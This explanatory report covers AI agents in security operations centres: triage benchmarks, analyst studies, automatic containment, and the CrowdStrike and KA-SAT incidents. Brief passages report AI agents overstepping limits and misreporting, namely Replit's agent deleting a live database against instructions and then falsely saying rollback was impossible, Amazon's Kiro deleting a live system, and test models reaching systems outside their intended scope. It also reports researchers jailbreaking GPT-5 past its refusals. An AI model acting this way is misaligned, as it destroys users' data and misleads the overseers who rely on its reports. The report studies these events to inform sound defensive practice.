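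The last step also depends entirely on the summary. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), an account of building an AI agent and using it in a working security operations center, cites a study with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents. In that study, summaries that a model wrote alone often left out critical details or contained factual errors. When analysts and the model wrote them together, the work took less effort and the summaries were more consistent.

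Eilertsen and colleagues ran each of four models 100 times on the attack and 100 times on a quiet period from the same server:

| Model | Attack judged malicious | Attack judged benign | Quiet period judged benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3 30B | 95% | 3% | 85% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 94% | 0% | 89% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 81% | 4% | 52% |

Nearly all the other verdicts were "uncertain". Without the searches, no model judged the attack malicious, so the correct verdicts depended on evidence from the logs. GPT-5-mini returned "uncertain" for every quiet run. It never missed the attack, but an analyst would still have had to check every harmless alert. The experiment used only one attack, so it measures how consistent the models are but provides little evidence of how they would handle a different one.

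### Five designs that missed attacks

Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, built a broader test called ALERT-BENCH. They replayed four days of recorded activity through a working SIEM and took a sample of 1,247 alerts, of which an attack had caused 225. An agent started with one alert and had to decide for itself what to search for. The researchers compared five designs, all running on GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025:

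| Design | How it works | Attack alerts missed |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes a few searches, then gives a verdict | 40% |
| Self-Refine | Reviews and revises its own verdict | 51% |
| ReAct | Chooses each search in the light of the last result | 52% |
| Self-Consistency | Takes a majority vote of three investigations | 54% |
| Chain-of-Verification | Writes and answers checking questions, then revises | 70% |

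The simplest design did best. Chain-of-Verification did worst, although it processed more than six times as much text for each alert.

The agents often treated an empty search as a sign that nothing was wrong. ReAct closed 99% of attack alerts when its searches found nothing, compared with 30% when at least one search returned a record. But a search can also find nothing because the agent looked for the wrong address or in the wrong hour. Across the five designs, agents closed alerts 1,148 times without finding any records, and 18% of those closures were wrong. Attack alerts also made up 18% of the whole test, so closing the same number of alerts at random would have worked just as well.

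Self-review introduced more errors than it corrected. Self-Refine changed 95 verdicts, correcting 16 and making 79 correct ones wrong. Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 and made 132 wrong. In most of Self-Refine's changes, the agent had found no new evidence and had only reinterpreted what it already had. A chatbot asked "are you sure?" may likewise change its answer without new evidence.

The agents also made about as many searches before closing an alert as before escalating it. Closing an alert needs a more thorough search than escalating it, because an analyst will review an escalated alert and can catch a mistake.

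Of the 225 attack alerts, 199 were escalated by at least one of the five designs, so most of the alerts that individual designs missed were recognisable. A SOC that ran all five and escalated any alert that at least one of them flagged would have missed only 12% of the attack alerts. It would also have sent analysts 143 harmless alerts and paid for five investigations of each alert.

### A design that missed 3%

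Tsegai and colleagues then built AIDA, which divides the work among several agents. One gathers evidence and commits to a verdict. Another sees the evidence but not the first agent's reasoning, and looks for contradictions and gaps. A third decides the case or sends it back for more searching. It can close an alert only if there is positive evidence that the activity was harmless (which an attacker may try to plant) or if the search was thorough enough to justify closing it.

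Using the same model on the same 1,247 alerts, AIDA missed seven of the attack alerts (3.1%) and raised 12 false alarms. It made about twice as many searches before closing an alert as before escalating one.

The debate between the agents probably didn't cause most of this large improvement. The final judge overruled the first agent 31 times, each time to cancel a false alarm, and never kept open an attack alert that the first agent would have closed. In a smaller test with 54 attack alerts, the first agent working alone caught 50, as many as the full system, while processing less than a fifth as much text. The gain in attacks caught more likely came from the first agent's instructions to record an empty search as a gap in the evidence.

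The test is also narrower than its size suggests. Two detection rules about web-server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. Escalating every alert from those two rules would have caught more attack alerts than AIDA did, with no false alarms. Somebody would have to know the answers to write that policy, but an agent could also score well just by treating web errors as suspicious. AIDA did badly on the rarer kinds of alert. It missed all three that came from scanning for open services. It also missed one of the two from the stage where the attacker gained administrator rights, which could matter more than missing a hundred web-error alerts.

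AIDA performed better on a second recording with more varied attacks, including password cracking and data theft. It caught 19 of the 20 attack alerts in a set of 337 alerts, with two false alarms.

Attacks are much rarer in real SOCs than in either recording. In Illinois, Yang and colleagues found that roughly one alert in 10,000 was real. If AIDA kept the same error rates in a SOC with that proportion and 10,000 alerts a day, it would escalate about 118 a day, 117 of them false. Analysts could handle 118 alerts much more easily than 10,000. At the 11 cents per alert that Tsegai and colleagues paid, investigating all 10,000 would cost about $1,100 a day.

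The researchers tried AIDA with newer models on 300 of the alerts. Qwen3.5 9B, which is small enough for an organisation to run on its own hardware, matched GPT-4.1. Gemma 4 31B caught all 54 attack alerts but raised 31 false alarms. The much larger GPT-OSS 120B missed 39% of the attack alerts. A SOC that changes its model therefore needs to test the whole system again, even if the new model is bigger.

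### Newer models on an easier task

Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026), in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, tested stronger models with SIABench, a benchmark that includes 100 alerts from a dataset published in 2023 and 35 from one published in 2017. The agent had to say whether each alert was real or false.

| Model | 2023 data: real alerts recognised | 2023 data: false alerts recognised | 2017 data: real alerts recognised | 2017 data: false alerts recognised |
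|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 4 of 5 | 30 of 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 of 50 | 46 of 50 | 4 of 5 | 27 of 30 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 47 of 50 | 42 of 50 | 4 of 5 | 26 of 30 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 43 of 50 | 32 of 50 | 4 of 5 | 14 of 30 |

GPT-5 missed 4% of the real alerts in the 2023 data, while the best of the five designs in ALERT-BENCH missed 40%. Part of the difference is that GPT-5 is a better model than GPT-4.1. But the task was also easier, because each alert came with a recording of the relevant network traffic, so the agent didn't have to work out where to look. The agents in ALERT-BENCH failed most visibly at that step.

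The 2017 data contain only five real alerts, so a score of four out of five is consistent with a true success rate from about 38% to 96%. Attack methods have changed since 2017, and both datasets were public before the developers trained GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the models' training data may have included material about them. Half of the alerts in the larger set were real, whereas hardly any are in a working security operations center.

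SIABench also includes 25 full investigations with 229 questions, such as which file an attacker downloaded and how they hid it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly answered an average of about 82% of the questions per case, but it got every answer right in only eight of the 25 cases. GPT-5 did so in five and the older GPT-4o in three. Models usually failed because an early mistake spoiled the answers that depended on it. A report that is 80% right may be a good start for an analyst who will continue the investigation, but it is a poor basis for closing a case.

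GPT-5 at first refused some of the tasks as violations of its usage policy, because analysing an attack can look like preparing one. The researchers got past the refusals with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to make a model ignore its safety rules. A SOC can hardly rely on jailbreaks during an incident, so it should find out beforehand which tasks its model refuses.

Neither benchmark includes the strongest models available at the end of 2026, which may well do better. They also don't compare the models with human analysts sorting the same alerts.

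### What analysts asked GPT-4

The best record of how analysts use a language model at work is already out of date. In *LLMs in the SOC*, Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025) studied 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at the security company eSentire sent to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. The analysts had volunteered and could use the model however they liked, as long as they didn't enter confidential data.

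The analysts mostly used the model to look up information and to write or edit text. In 31% of queries they asked about commands, typically pasting one in and asking what it did. In another 22% they asked the model to write or improve text such as an incident report, and 11% concerned code. They asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious, in only about 4%. Use was very uneven, with one analyst sending about 600 queries. It rose from fewer than 10 queries a day in the first summer to more than 30 in early 2024.

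Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts want evidence and prefer to make the decisions themselves, and CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, said the same when it announced the study. The figures fit that conclusion, but a simpler explanation is that asking this GPT-4 for a verdict would often have been pointless, because it had no access to the internet or the SOC's systems and couldn't look up whether a login was normal for a given user. When explaining commands, the model also often pointed out suspicious behaviour and suggested what to do next without being asked. The study didn't measure whether the answers were right or whether the analysts' decisions improved.

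An agent connected to the SIEM removes the obstacle that made verdicts useless in 2023. It also changes the order of work, because an analyst who receives a finished investigation starts from the agent's conclusion. The eSentire analysts had a question in mind before they turned to the model.

For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), Thurner, Jost and colleagues interviewed 25 people who work in security operations centres at 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. Most still wanted a person to check language models' work, and many doubted that general-purpose models had enough information about their networks. At one company, a model kept flagging the nightly backups because large encrypted transfers at night look like data theft. But some interviewees already used models for much more than answering questions. The security chief of a company with more than 150,000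 employees said the company used a language model to sort "impossible traveller" alerts, in which one account logs in from two distant places within too short a time.

The same security chief described how their worries had changed: "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks." Interviewees rated over-reliance as the most serious of five risks, above made-up answers. One SOC manager expected human review to disappear gradually. Because the model works well, a busy analyst skips one review, then another, until the model is making decisions that nobody has formally assigned to it. A few interviewees admitted that they didn't always check its output. The interviewees were volunteers with an interest in language models, and their complaints about the models may soon be out of date. The problem of skipped reviews is less likely to go away, because analysts skip more of them as the models improve.

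### Why wrongly closed alerts stay hidden

When an agent escalates a harmless alert, an analyst looks at it, finds nothing and may complain. The mistake wastes some time, or interrupts the business if software acts on the alert automatically, but people find out about it. When the agent closes an alert about a real attack, nothing prompts an analyst to look at it, so the SOC may never learn of the mistake, or may learn of it only when a ransom note arrives months later.

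The usual measures of success make this worse. Of the five designs in ALERT-BENCH, Self-Consistency sent analysts the fewest alerts, 8.5% of the total, but it missed 54% of the attack alerts. A manager who judged the agents by how few alerts they sent would have chosen it over Direct-Prompt, which missed fewer attack alerts. Analysts' feedback has the same bias, because they can only comment on the alerts they see. If the SOC adjusts the agent in response to their complaints, the agent will tend to escalate fewer and fewer alerts.

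The share of closures that are correct is no better as a guide, because harmless alerts so heavily outnumber real ones.

An attack often sets off many alerts, which gives the SOC more than one chance to catch it. If an agent had a 40% chance of missing each alert, independent of the others, it would miss every alert from an attack that set off ten about once in 10,000 times. But an agent tends to make the same mistake on similar alerts, and a careful intruder may set off only one.

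### Checking a sample of closed alerts

The obvious remedy is for people to re-examine some of the closed alerts, chosen at random. Suppose an agent closes 1,000 alerts a day and is wrong about 1 in 500, so that it wrongly closes two. An analyst rechecks 50. The chance that the sample contains at least one of the two is

1 − (950/1000 × 949/999) ≈ 9.8%.

The analyst finds an error on about one day in ten. Over those ten days, the agent wrongly closes 20 alerts and the check finds one of them. At ten minutes per alert, the check takes more than eight hours of an analyst's time each day. To have a 90% chance of finding an error on any given day, the analyst would have to recheck about 680 of the 1,000 alerts, so the agent would save very little work.

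A random check is therefore a poor way to catch individual attacks, though it can measure how often the agent is wrong. If the analyst rechecks 1,500 alerts over a month and finds no errors, the SOC can be about 95% confident that the agent's error rate is below 1 in 500. This assumes that the analyst recognises every error, which is optimistic if the agent's plausible explanation is on the screen, so the analyst should investigate each alert before reading the agent's reasons.

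The method fails when real attacks are very rare. If one closed alert in 10,000 is a missed attack, 50 checks a day will find one about every 200 days.

A SOC is more likely to find mistakes if it samples some kinds of alerts more heavily than others. The results of ALERT-BENCH suggest checking more of the alerts that an agent closed after its searches came back empty. Alerts about administrator accounts also deserve extra checks, because a mistake there does more harm. Some of the sample should still be random so that reviewers can find kinds of error they didn't expect.

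The SOC can also stage attacks and count how many of the resulting alerts the agent closes. A hundred staged alerts are enough to distinguish an agent that misses 3% from one that misses 40%. This measures the most important error without waiting for a real intruder, but it covers only attacks the staff have thought of. When a real intrusion is discovered, they should also check whether the agent had closed any earlier alerts about it.

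### Junior analysts and tired ones

Sorting alerts is tedious, but it teaches new analysts what normal activity looks like on their network. If an agent takes over the routine cases, new analysts get less practice before they have to judge the difficult ones. Some of the people Thurner and colleagues interviewed thought only experts could reliably spot a model's mistakes, although others thought juniors gain the most from using it.

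The evidence that analysts are losing skill is still weak. One experienced analyst in those interviews predicted a generation that couldn't run a SOC without language models, but the study didn't test anyone's ability. Thurner and colleagues suggest an experiment in which senior and junior analysts sort alerts under time pressure, with and without a model's help. It would measure over-reliance, and repeating it with the same people over several years could show whether their unaided skill declines.

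Juniors also reportedly learn faster with these tools. The security chief with the "impossible traveller" system said that a training assistant built on a language model had made onboarding much quicker, particularly in an office in India with high staff turnover. At another company, juniors ask a searchable knowledge base instead of interrupting their seniors. Both reports come from people who introduced the tools. Juniors who know the answers to training questions may still not notice when an investigation has gone wrong.

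Junior analysts could also use the daily sample to practise on ordinary cases. They would investigate the 50 closed alerts without help, then check the agent's work by comparing its conclusions with their own. This would give the SOC a record of how well they do unaided, which would show any loss of skill.

Supporters of AI triage reply that tired people miss alerts too. This is a strong argument, especially where many alerts get no attention. Suppose a team can investigate only 200 of its 1,000 daily alerts and has no good way of choosing them. Even if the analysts make no mistakes, they will find 20% of the attack alerts. An agent that investigates all 1,000 but misses 40% of the attack alerts will find 60%.

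The comparison favours the agent most when it reads alerts that people would otherwise have ignored. The comparison is less clear when the agent replaces an analyst who would have read them, because neither benchmark measured how many attacks analysts miss on the same alerts. Many of the people Thurner and colleagues interviewed described economic pressure to adopt the technology. A SOC under that pressure may use the agent to cut staff instead of covering the backlog, which would leave fewer people to recheck the alerts the agent closes.

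## The CrowdStrike outage and security software that acts by itself

Security software that changes machines by itself can do damage that everyone notices within minutes, while an AI agent that wrongly closes an alert can leave an attack hidden for months. On 19 July 2024, the American security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. No AI model made the error, but the outage is relevant because CrowdStrike's software had deep access to all these machines, and the company had not first tried the update on a few of them. Organisations that want software to stop intruders automatically have to give it similar access.

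### Twenty values for twenty-one fields

CrowdStrike's customers install a program called a sensor on each computer. The sensor watches for signs of an attack and can block it. Part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of Windows, where a fault can crash the whole computer.

CrowdStrike updates the sensor in two ways. It releases new versions of the software, which contain the sensor's code and AI models. Between versions, it sends out small files that specify what behaviour the existing code should look for, so that customers quickly get protection against new methods of attack. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), these files hold pattern-matching rules that its engineers write, and are separate from the AI models.

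One of these files caused the outage. It contained rules for detecting the misuse of named pipes, which Windows programs use to pass data to each other. The format for these rules had 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values to compare them with. Nobody noticed the mismatch for nearly five months:

1. In February 2024, CrowdStrike released the sensor version that introduced the new format.
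2. In the tests, the 21st field always contained a wildcard, which matches anything. The sensor therefore never had to look up the missing value, and the tests passed.
3. Between 5 March and 24 April, the company released four sets of rules in this format. They also left the 21st field open, and they worked.
4. On 19 July it released two more. One of them required a particular value in the 21st field.
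5. An automatic checker, the Content Validator, compared the new rules with the written definition of the format, which listed 21 fields, and passed them.
6. On customers' computers, the sensor tried to read a 21st value from a list of 20. It read memory beyond the end of the list, and Windows crashed.

The validator was a poor check because it relied on the same wrong definition as the rules. Running the file on one ordinary computer would have exposed the fault. The Stack also criticized CrowdStrike for using a validator in place of tests on real machines.

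CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that the company released the rules because of the tests in March, its trust in the validator and the four earlier successful releases. But those releases were no evidence that the 21st field worked, since none of the earlier rules had used it.

### 78 minutes to withdraw, ten days to repair

CrowdStrike already released new versions of the sensor in stages. It installed them on its own computers first, then on those of early adopters, and only then offered them to everyone. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. Neither safeguard applied to the rule files, so customers with an older version of the sensor also received the faulty file, unless that version dated from before February.

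The company had a reason for the difference, because a rule that arrives a day late may miss an attack. But this update was meant to gather data on possible new attack techniques, so a delay of a few hours would probably have done customers very little harm.

CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, 78 minutes later. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the file affected 8.5 million devices. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to organisations that run critical services. Fortune (2024) reported that the outage disrupted banks, hospitals and retailers, and airlines were still recovering the next day.

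Withdrawing the file protected only the computers that had not yet received it. The sensor loads early when Windows starts, so an affected computer usually crashed again before it could download a correction. The remedy, according to GeekWire, was to start the computer in safe mode, without most added software, and delete the file. Staff had to do this on each machine unless administrators found a way to automate it, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage*. Many computers with encrypted disks also needed a recovery key. At 15 minutes each, repairing 8.5 million computers by hand would take about two million hours.

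CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that more than 97% of Windows sensors were back online by 24 July and about 99% by 29 July, a level within normal week-to-week variation.

### What staged release can catch

CrowdStrike corrected the number of fields, added a check that stops the sensor from reading past the end of the list, and began testing every field with a specific value. These changes prevent the same crash from recurring, but staged release is more useful against unforeseen faults. CrowdStrike now sends each new rule file to a small test group first, then to successively larger groups called rings. At each stage, it waits and collects data from the machines before continuing the release or withdrawing the file. Customers can also decide when and where to install these files.

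The first group can be small if a fault is common. Nearly every computer that loaded the file of 19 July crashed, so a hundred computers and a ten-minute wait would have been plenty. Rarer faults need a larger group. If a fault crashes one computer in 1,000, the chance of seeing it at least once among 3,000 computers is

1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

This assumes that the first group resembles the rest. A group of office laptops may never show a fault that occurs only on hospital equipment.

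The drawback of staging is that the last group gets its protection later. In an emergency the company can shorten the waits between groups, but it has little reason to skip the first group.

The outage exposed a limit of rollback, which means returning to the previous version. A company can withdraw a file from its own servers in seconds, but it can't send instructions to a computer that crashes when it starts. For rollback to work on such a computer, the sensor has to keep the last file that worked and return to it by itself after a failed start.

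### A correct program with a wrong verdict

Security software can cause the same kind of damage without malfunctioning. On 21 April 2010, an update to McAfee's antivirus software made it mistake svchost.exe, a Windows file that runs many background services, for a virus on some Windows XP computers. The software quarantined the file, moving it to where Windows couldn't run it. Many computers then restarted repeatedly or lost their network connection. McAfee withdrew the update within hours, but staff had to repair the affected computers by hand.

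CrowdStrike's sensor failed while applying a rule, whereas McAfee's program applied a bad rule as instructed. A validator that checks only a rule's format can't catch a bad rule that is correctly formatted. Testing the rule on real computers can catch it, and CrowdStrike lists a sudden rise in false positives among the problems its new deployment rings are meant to reveal.

Quarantine is more cautious than deletion because software can put a quarantined file back but may be unable to recover a deleted one. The McAfee case shows that quarantine is reversible only if the computer still works well enough to receive the command to restore the file. In January 2023, a faulty rule in Microsoft Defender deleted program shortcuts from users' desktops and menus. Withdrawing the rule didn't bring the shortcuts back, so Microsoft had to publish a script to recreate them.

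### The case for automatic containment

Despite these risks, there is a good argument for letting software contain an attack before a person has looked at it, for instance by isolating a computer. An isolated computer usually stays connected only to the security team, so an analyst can investigate and release it remotely.

The argument depends on how quickly attackers spread. The first computer they enter is rarely the one they want, so they use it to reach others. Security companies call the time this takes "breakout time". In the criminal intrusions CrowdStrike recorded in 2024, it averaged 48 minutes, and the fastest took 51 seconds. CrowdStrike sells automatic response and counts only the intrusions it sees, but the Illinois attacker was also fast. If an alert waits half an hour in the queue and an analyst takes 20 minutes to investigate it, an attacker moving at CrowdStrike's average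 speed has already reached another computer. A business that stops the attack at the first laptop only has to reinstall that one, instead of recovering several hundred from ransomware, which can halt its work for weeks.

AI is making attacks faster and cheaper. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise since September in attacks that use AI agents. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) explains that attackers are using software originally built to test an organisation's defences, often combined with cheap open models. The most prominent of these tools, Artex, was reportedly behind a breach of the European Commission in October. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* cites a count of 8,105 machines running such tools.

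The NCSC found that these attacks exploited no new kinds of weakness. The agents search more thoroughly than people and learn immediately from failed attempts, so they can take minutes to find a forgotten password that might otherwise have gone unnoticed for years. They are also noisy, which makes them easy to detect, at least for now. This strengthens the case for automatic containment, because software is less likely to be wrong when it responds to an obvious attack.

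The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the strongest models against a better-defended network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network whose designers had left no deliberate way in. The models started without login credentials and had to gain control of the research division's Windows systems. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

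| Model | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.6 hours | $429 |

Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. These times cover the whole attack, so they aren't comparable with breakout times.

The network was easier to attack than a well-run real one. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that nobody was watching it or responding, that a router error let the models reach internal systems from the start, and that the testers had turned off one of Windows' password protections. The testers had also disabled the models' own safeguards. But automatic protection was running on the computers and didn't stop the models. The NCSC thinks it possible, and perhaps likely, that the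 newest models could break into some British companies' networks unaided, and expects open models to have comparable abilities during 2027.

Fifteen hours is a long time if somebody is on duty and something raises an alarm. But it is less than the 16 hours between five in the afternoon and nine the next morning, so a company whose security staff work office hours could lose its network overnight without anyone seeing an alert. The company can hire a night shift, pay another company to monitor its network, or let software contain attacks until morning. The AISI result is a good reason to do one of these, but it doesn't show that containment has to happen within seconds.

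### Agents that did damage

Attackers can automate more freely than defenders. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, summarises the reasons given by Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture. An attacker's agent gets a clear signal when it succeeds, and a failed attempt usually does the attacker little harm. A defender's agent works on systems that people are using, often with no clear sign of whether its action helped. A firewall rule that blocks the wrong traffic can cause the disruption it was meant to prevent. Chismon concludes that agents aren't yet ready to defend networks without a person weighing each action. The NCSC nevertheless wants agents that can do this. Professional Security's *Cyber Shield comments* describes the NCSC's plan for a national system in which some agents look for weaknesses and others respond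 to attacks in real time.

Public examples of a defensive AI agent causing an outage are hard to find. That is weak evidence that these agents are safe, because few organisations let them act alone and those that do have little reason to publicise mistakes. Better-documented cases come from software development, where agents already have administrator privileges.

In July 2025 an AI agent from the company Replit deleted the live database of the investor Jason Lemkin, who was trying out the agent and had told it not to change anything. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent then wrongly told him that a rollback was impossible, but he recovered the data. Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones. For security teams too, an agent's own account of the damage after it has made a mistake is a bad guide to what can be repaired.

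In December 2025, engineers at Amazon's cloud business let its Kiro agent make changes to a live system. The agent deleted and rebuilt part of the system, which interrupted a service for customers in one region for 13 hours. Amazon blamed the engineers' excessive access permissions, not the AI. Both could have been at fault, since tighter permissions would have stopped the agent from carrying out a bad decision.

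A different problem appeared in the summer of 2026, when models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests, mostly by simple means such as reusing exposed passwords. The tests show that an agent may act outside the network its operators intended, and a defensive agent with powerful credentials could do the same. Because the agents in these tests were attacking, the results don't measure how often defensive agents make errors.

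### When to act without review

Suppose the software has to decide whether to isolate a machine before anyone has checked the alert. Let p be the probability that the attack is real, L the loss that isolation would avoid if it is, and C the cost of isolating the machine if it isn't. Acting is better on average if

p·L > (1 − p)·C,

which is the same as

p > C/(C + L).

The threshold is low if a wrong action is cheap compared with a missed attack. With invented but plausible figures for a laptop and for a control server that sends commands to satellites, it comes out as follows:

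| Machine | Cost of a wrong action, C | Loss avoided, L | Act if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | $500 | $50,000 | about 1% |
| Control server | $1 million | $2 million | about 33% |

In the earlier example, about 9% of the detector's roughly 110 daily alerts are real. If all the alerts concern laptops, isolating each affected laptop costs about $50,000 in false alarms and avoids about $495,000 in losses. If they all concern control servers, isolating each affected server costs about $100 million in false alarms and avoids only about $20 million in losses. The software should therefore isolate laptops immediately but refer server alerts to a person.

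Only about one in 10,000 of the Illinois alerts was connected to a successful attack, so even isolating laptops would be a mistake. False alarms would cost about $5 million for each $50,000 loss avoided.

The formula compares acting with doing nothing, but the usual alternative is to wait for an analyst. If the analyst would arrive in time to prevent 90% of the loss, acting immediately saves only the remaining 10%. For the laptop, this reduces L to $5,000 and raises the threshold to about 9%, which makes the same alert a borderline case. For the server, the threshold rises to 83%. Automatic containment is therefore more useful to a team with no analysts on duty after hours than to one that responds quickly.

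Quick review afterwards also helps. If an analyst can release a wrongly isolated laptop within minutes, C might fall from $500 to $50, which would bring the threshold back down to 1%. Isolating a computer while keeping its connection to the security team is therefore better than switching it off.

### Where the rule fails

The rule depends on an accurate estimate of p. Software often reports a confidence score, but a score of 0.6 doesn't mean that 60% of such alerts are real. If an alert about the control server has that score but the true probability is 10%, using the score as p leads to action, at an average net cost of $700,000 each time.

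A security team can check the scores by counting how many past alerts with a given score turned out to be real. This is feasible for laptops. If none of 300 such alerts was real, the team can be about 95% confident that p, the probability that such an alert is real, is below 1%. Alerts about control servers are much rarer, so the team has the least data for the decisions where an error does the most harm. An attacker who knows that the software acts automatically may also fake an attack to make it shut the server down.

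Raising the probability that an alarm is real is easier than estimating that probability precisely. The NCSC recommends planting honeytokens, such as a false password or a file that no legitimate user has reason to open. Almost anyone who uses or opens one is either an intruder or a colleague running a scan, so software can respond to that alarm with much more confidence than to unusual traffic.

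The damage from a wrong action can be just as uncertain, because few organisations know everything that depends on an old server. ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* reports that Chismon wants research on whether AI can examine a program and identify every network connection it could make. If it can, a defender would know what might break before blocking a connection.

A more basic fault is that the rule treats each machine separately. Suppose a company has 10,000 laptops, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of being wrongly isolated on any day. If the errors are independent, the help desk deals with about ten cases a day. If they all come from one faulty update, which isolates every laptop on one day in 1,000, the average is still ten a day, and p, C and L for each laptop are unchanged, so the rule gives the same answer. But on that day nobody can work, and a help desk that can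 repair 100 laptops a day needs more than three months to catch up. The NCSC's own criteria for automated actions handle this better because they include an action's reach as well as its impact, the importance of the system, and how predictable and reversible the result is.

One remedy is to limit how many machines the software may isolate without approval. A limit of 20 laptops an hour would keep the cost of a faulty rule to about $10,000 an hour. But a faulty rule and a fast attack can't be distinguished by the number of alarms alone, so the limit would also stop the software from containing ransomware that reaches hundreds of laptops in a few minutes, which is when automatic containment is most valuable.

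Analysts can often use other evidence to distinguish an attack from a faulty rule. An attack tends to spread between machines that have been in contact, while a faulty rule causes alarms on unrelated machines soon after an update. If the company releases rules in stages, a faulty rule will also cause alarms only in the first group of machines to receive it. An analyst on call could check this evidence within a few minutes, then raise the limit for an attack or withdraw a faulty rule. Changes to an AI agent, including a new model, new instructions or wider permissions, need the same staged release because every copy of the agent may start making the same mistake at once.

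## The KA-SAT attack and decision systems that are fed false information

On 24 February 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine, attackers used the KA-SAT satellite network's own management system to send valid commands that disabled tens of thousands of modems. AI played no part in the attack. But where AI interprets data and recommends or takes action, an attacker may be able to cause harm by changing the data, without sending any commands.

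### From a login to 40,000 dead modems

The KA-SAT satellite provides broadband to Europe and parts of the Middle East. The American company Viasat bought it in 2021, but Skylogic, a subsidiary of the French operator Eutelsat, still ran the network on the ground. The sequence of events below comes from Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) and a 2023 talk by Mark Colaluca, the company's security chief.

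1. On the evening of 23 February, someone tried several times to log in to a VPN, an encrypted connection that administrators used to reach the management centre in Turin. Hours later, a login worked.
2. The intruders moved through the management network to the part that controls the modems.
3. At about 03:02 UTC on 24 February, modems inside Ukraine began flooding the network with traffic, which made it hard for other modems to stay online. As staff forced the hostile modems off, others took their place.
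4. The intruders sent management commands to a large number of modems at once. These overwrote key data in each modem's memory, so that it could no longer join the network.
5. From about 04:15 UTC, modems across much of Europe dropped off over some 45 minutes and did not try to reconnect.

The commands disabled 40,000 to 45,000 of the 110,000 to 120,000 modems on the network, according to CyberScoop's *Satellite hack on eve of Ukraine war was a coordinated, multi-pronged assault*. Viasat's servers also received more than 100,000 requests in five minutes, so a modem that lost its connection could not reconnect. These floods of requests continued for several weeks.

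In its 2022 report, Viasat blamed a misconfigured VPN for the break-in. But The Record's *NSA, Viasat say 2022 hack was two incidents* quotes Colaluca as saying a year later that the company still didn't know how the attackers had first got in. They had not used a default password or a previously unknown software flaw, and Viasat had considered whether an insider helped them.

Accounts also differ on how the destructive program reached the modems. The security company SentinelOne identified it as a "wiper", a program that erases data, and called it AcidRain. According to The Record's *Viasat confirms report of wiper malware used in Ukraine cyberattack*, Viasat accepted this and confirmed that the program had run through a legitimate management command. The company said at the time that it had no evidence that its normal software updates had been misused. According to The Record's report on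 the 2023 talk, however, the intruders reached a server that delivered those updates and used it to send the wiper. In both accounts, the modems accepted what the network's own control system sent them.

Viasat wrote that a factory reset would fully restore the modems, while the British government quoted the company as saying that they could not be repaired. The difference mattered little to customers, because a modem that couldn't join the network couldn't download a repair, much as computers that crashed on startup couldn't download CrowdStrike's fix. Some modems received an update over the air, but Viasat had shipped nearly 30,000 replacements by 30 March.

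### Ukraine's army and 5,800 wind turbines

On 10 May 2022 the United States, Britain and the European Union blamed Russia for the KA-SAT attack. Russia has not claimed responsibility. The UK government's *Russia behind cyber-attack with Europe-wide impact an hour before Ukraine invasion* calls Russian responsibility "almost certain" and names the Ukrainian military as the probable main target. In the American statement, *Attribution of Russia's Malicious Cyber Activity Against Ukraine*, Blinken (2022) says the aim was to disrupt Ukrainian command and control.

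The attack probably disrupted Ukrainian military communications less than early reports suggested. In March 2022 Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cybersecurity official, spoke of a "really huge loss in communications", and news outlets took him to mean military communications. He later told Zero Day, in *Viasat Hack "Did Not" Have Huge Impact on Ukrainian Military Communications*, that satellite links were only a backup and that the armed forces relied mainly on landlines, which kept working. Critics replied that landlines don't reach soldiers at the front. Zhora stood by his account, and a person who had worked with the Ukrainian military said that it didn't have enough Viasat equipment for the loss to matter greatly. A Ukrainian official has reasons to play down a Russian success, but EuRepoC (2023), a European database of cyber incidents, also judged the effect on the military and police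 to be limited.

The German manufacturer Enercon lost remote monitoring and control of 5,800 wind turbines in central Europe, with a total capacity of 11 gigawatts. The turbines kept running, and grid operators could still reduce their output. Over 95% had been reconnected by 19 April, nearly eight weeks after the attack, according to Enercon's statement in Evwind's *Over 95 per cent of wind turbines back online*. Technicians had replaced modems or moved wind farms to mobile networks. Many of the farms had no second connection, so Enercon began offering one. The attack also disrupted emergency services in France, according to Raju and Saalman's *Space attacks and cyberattacks in Ukraine*.

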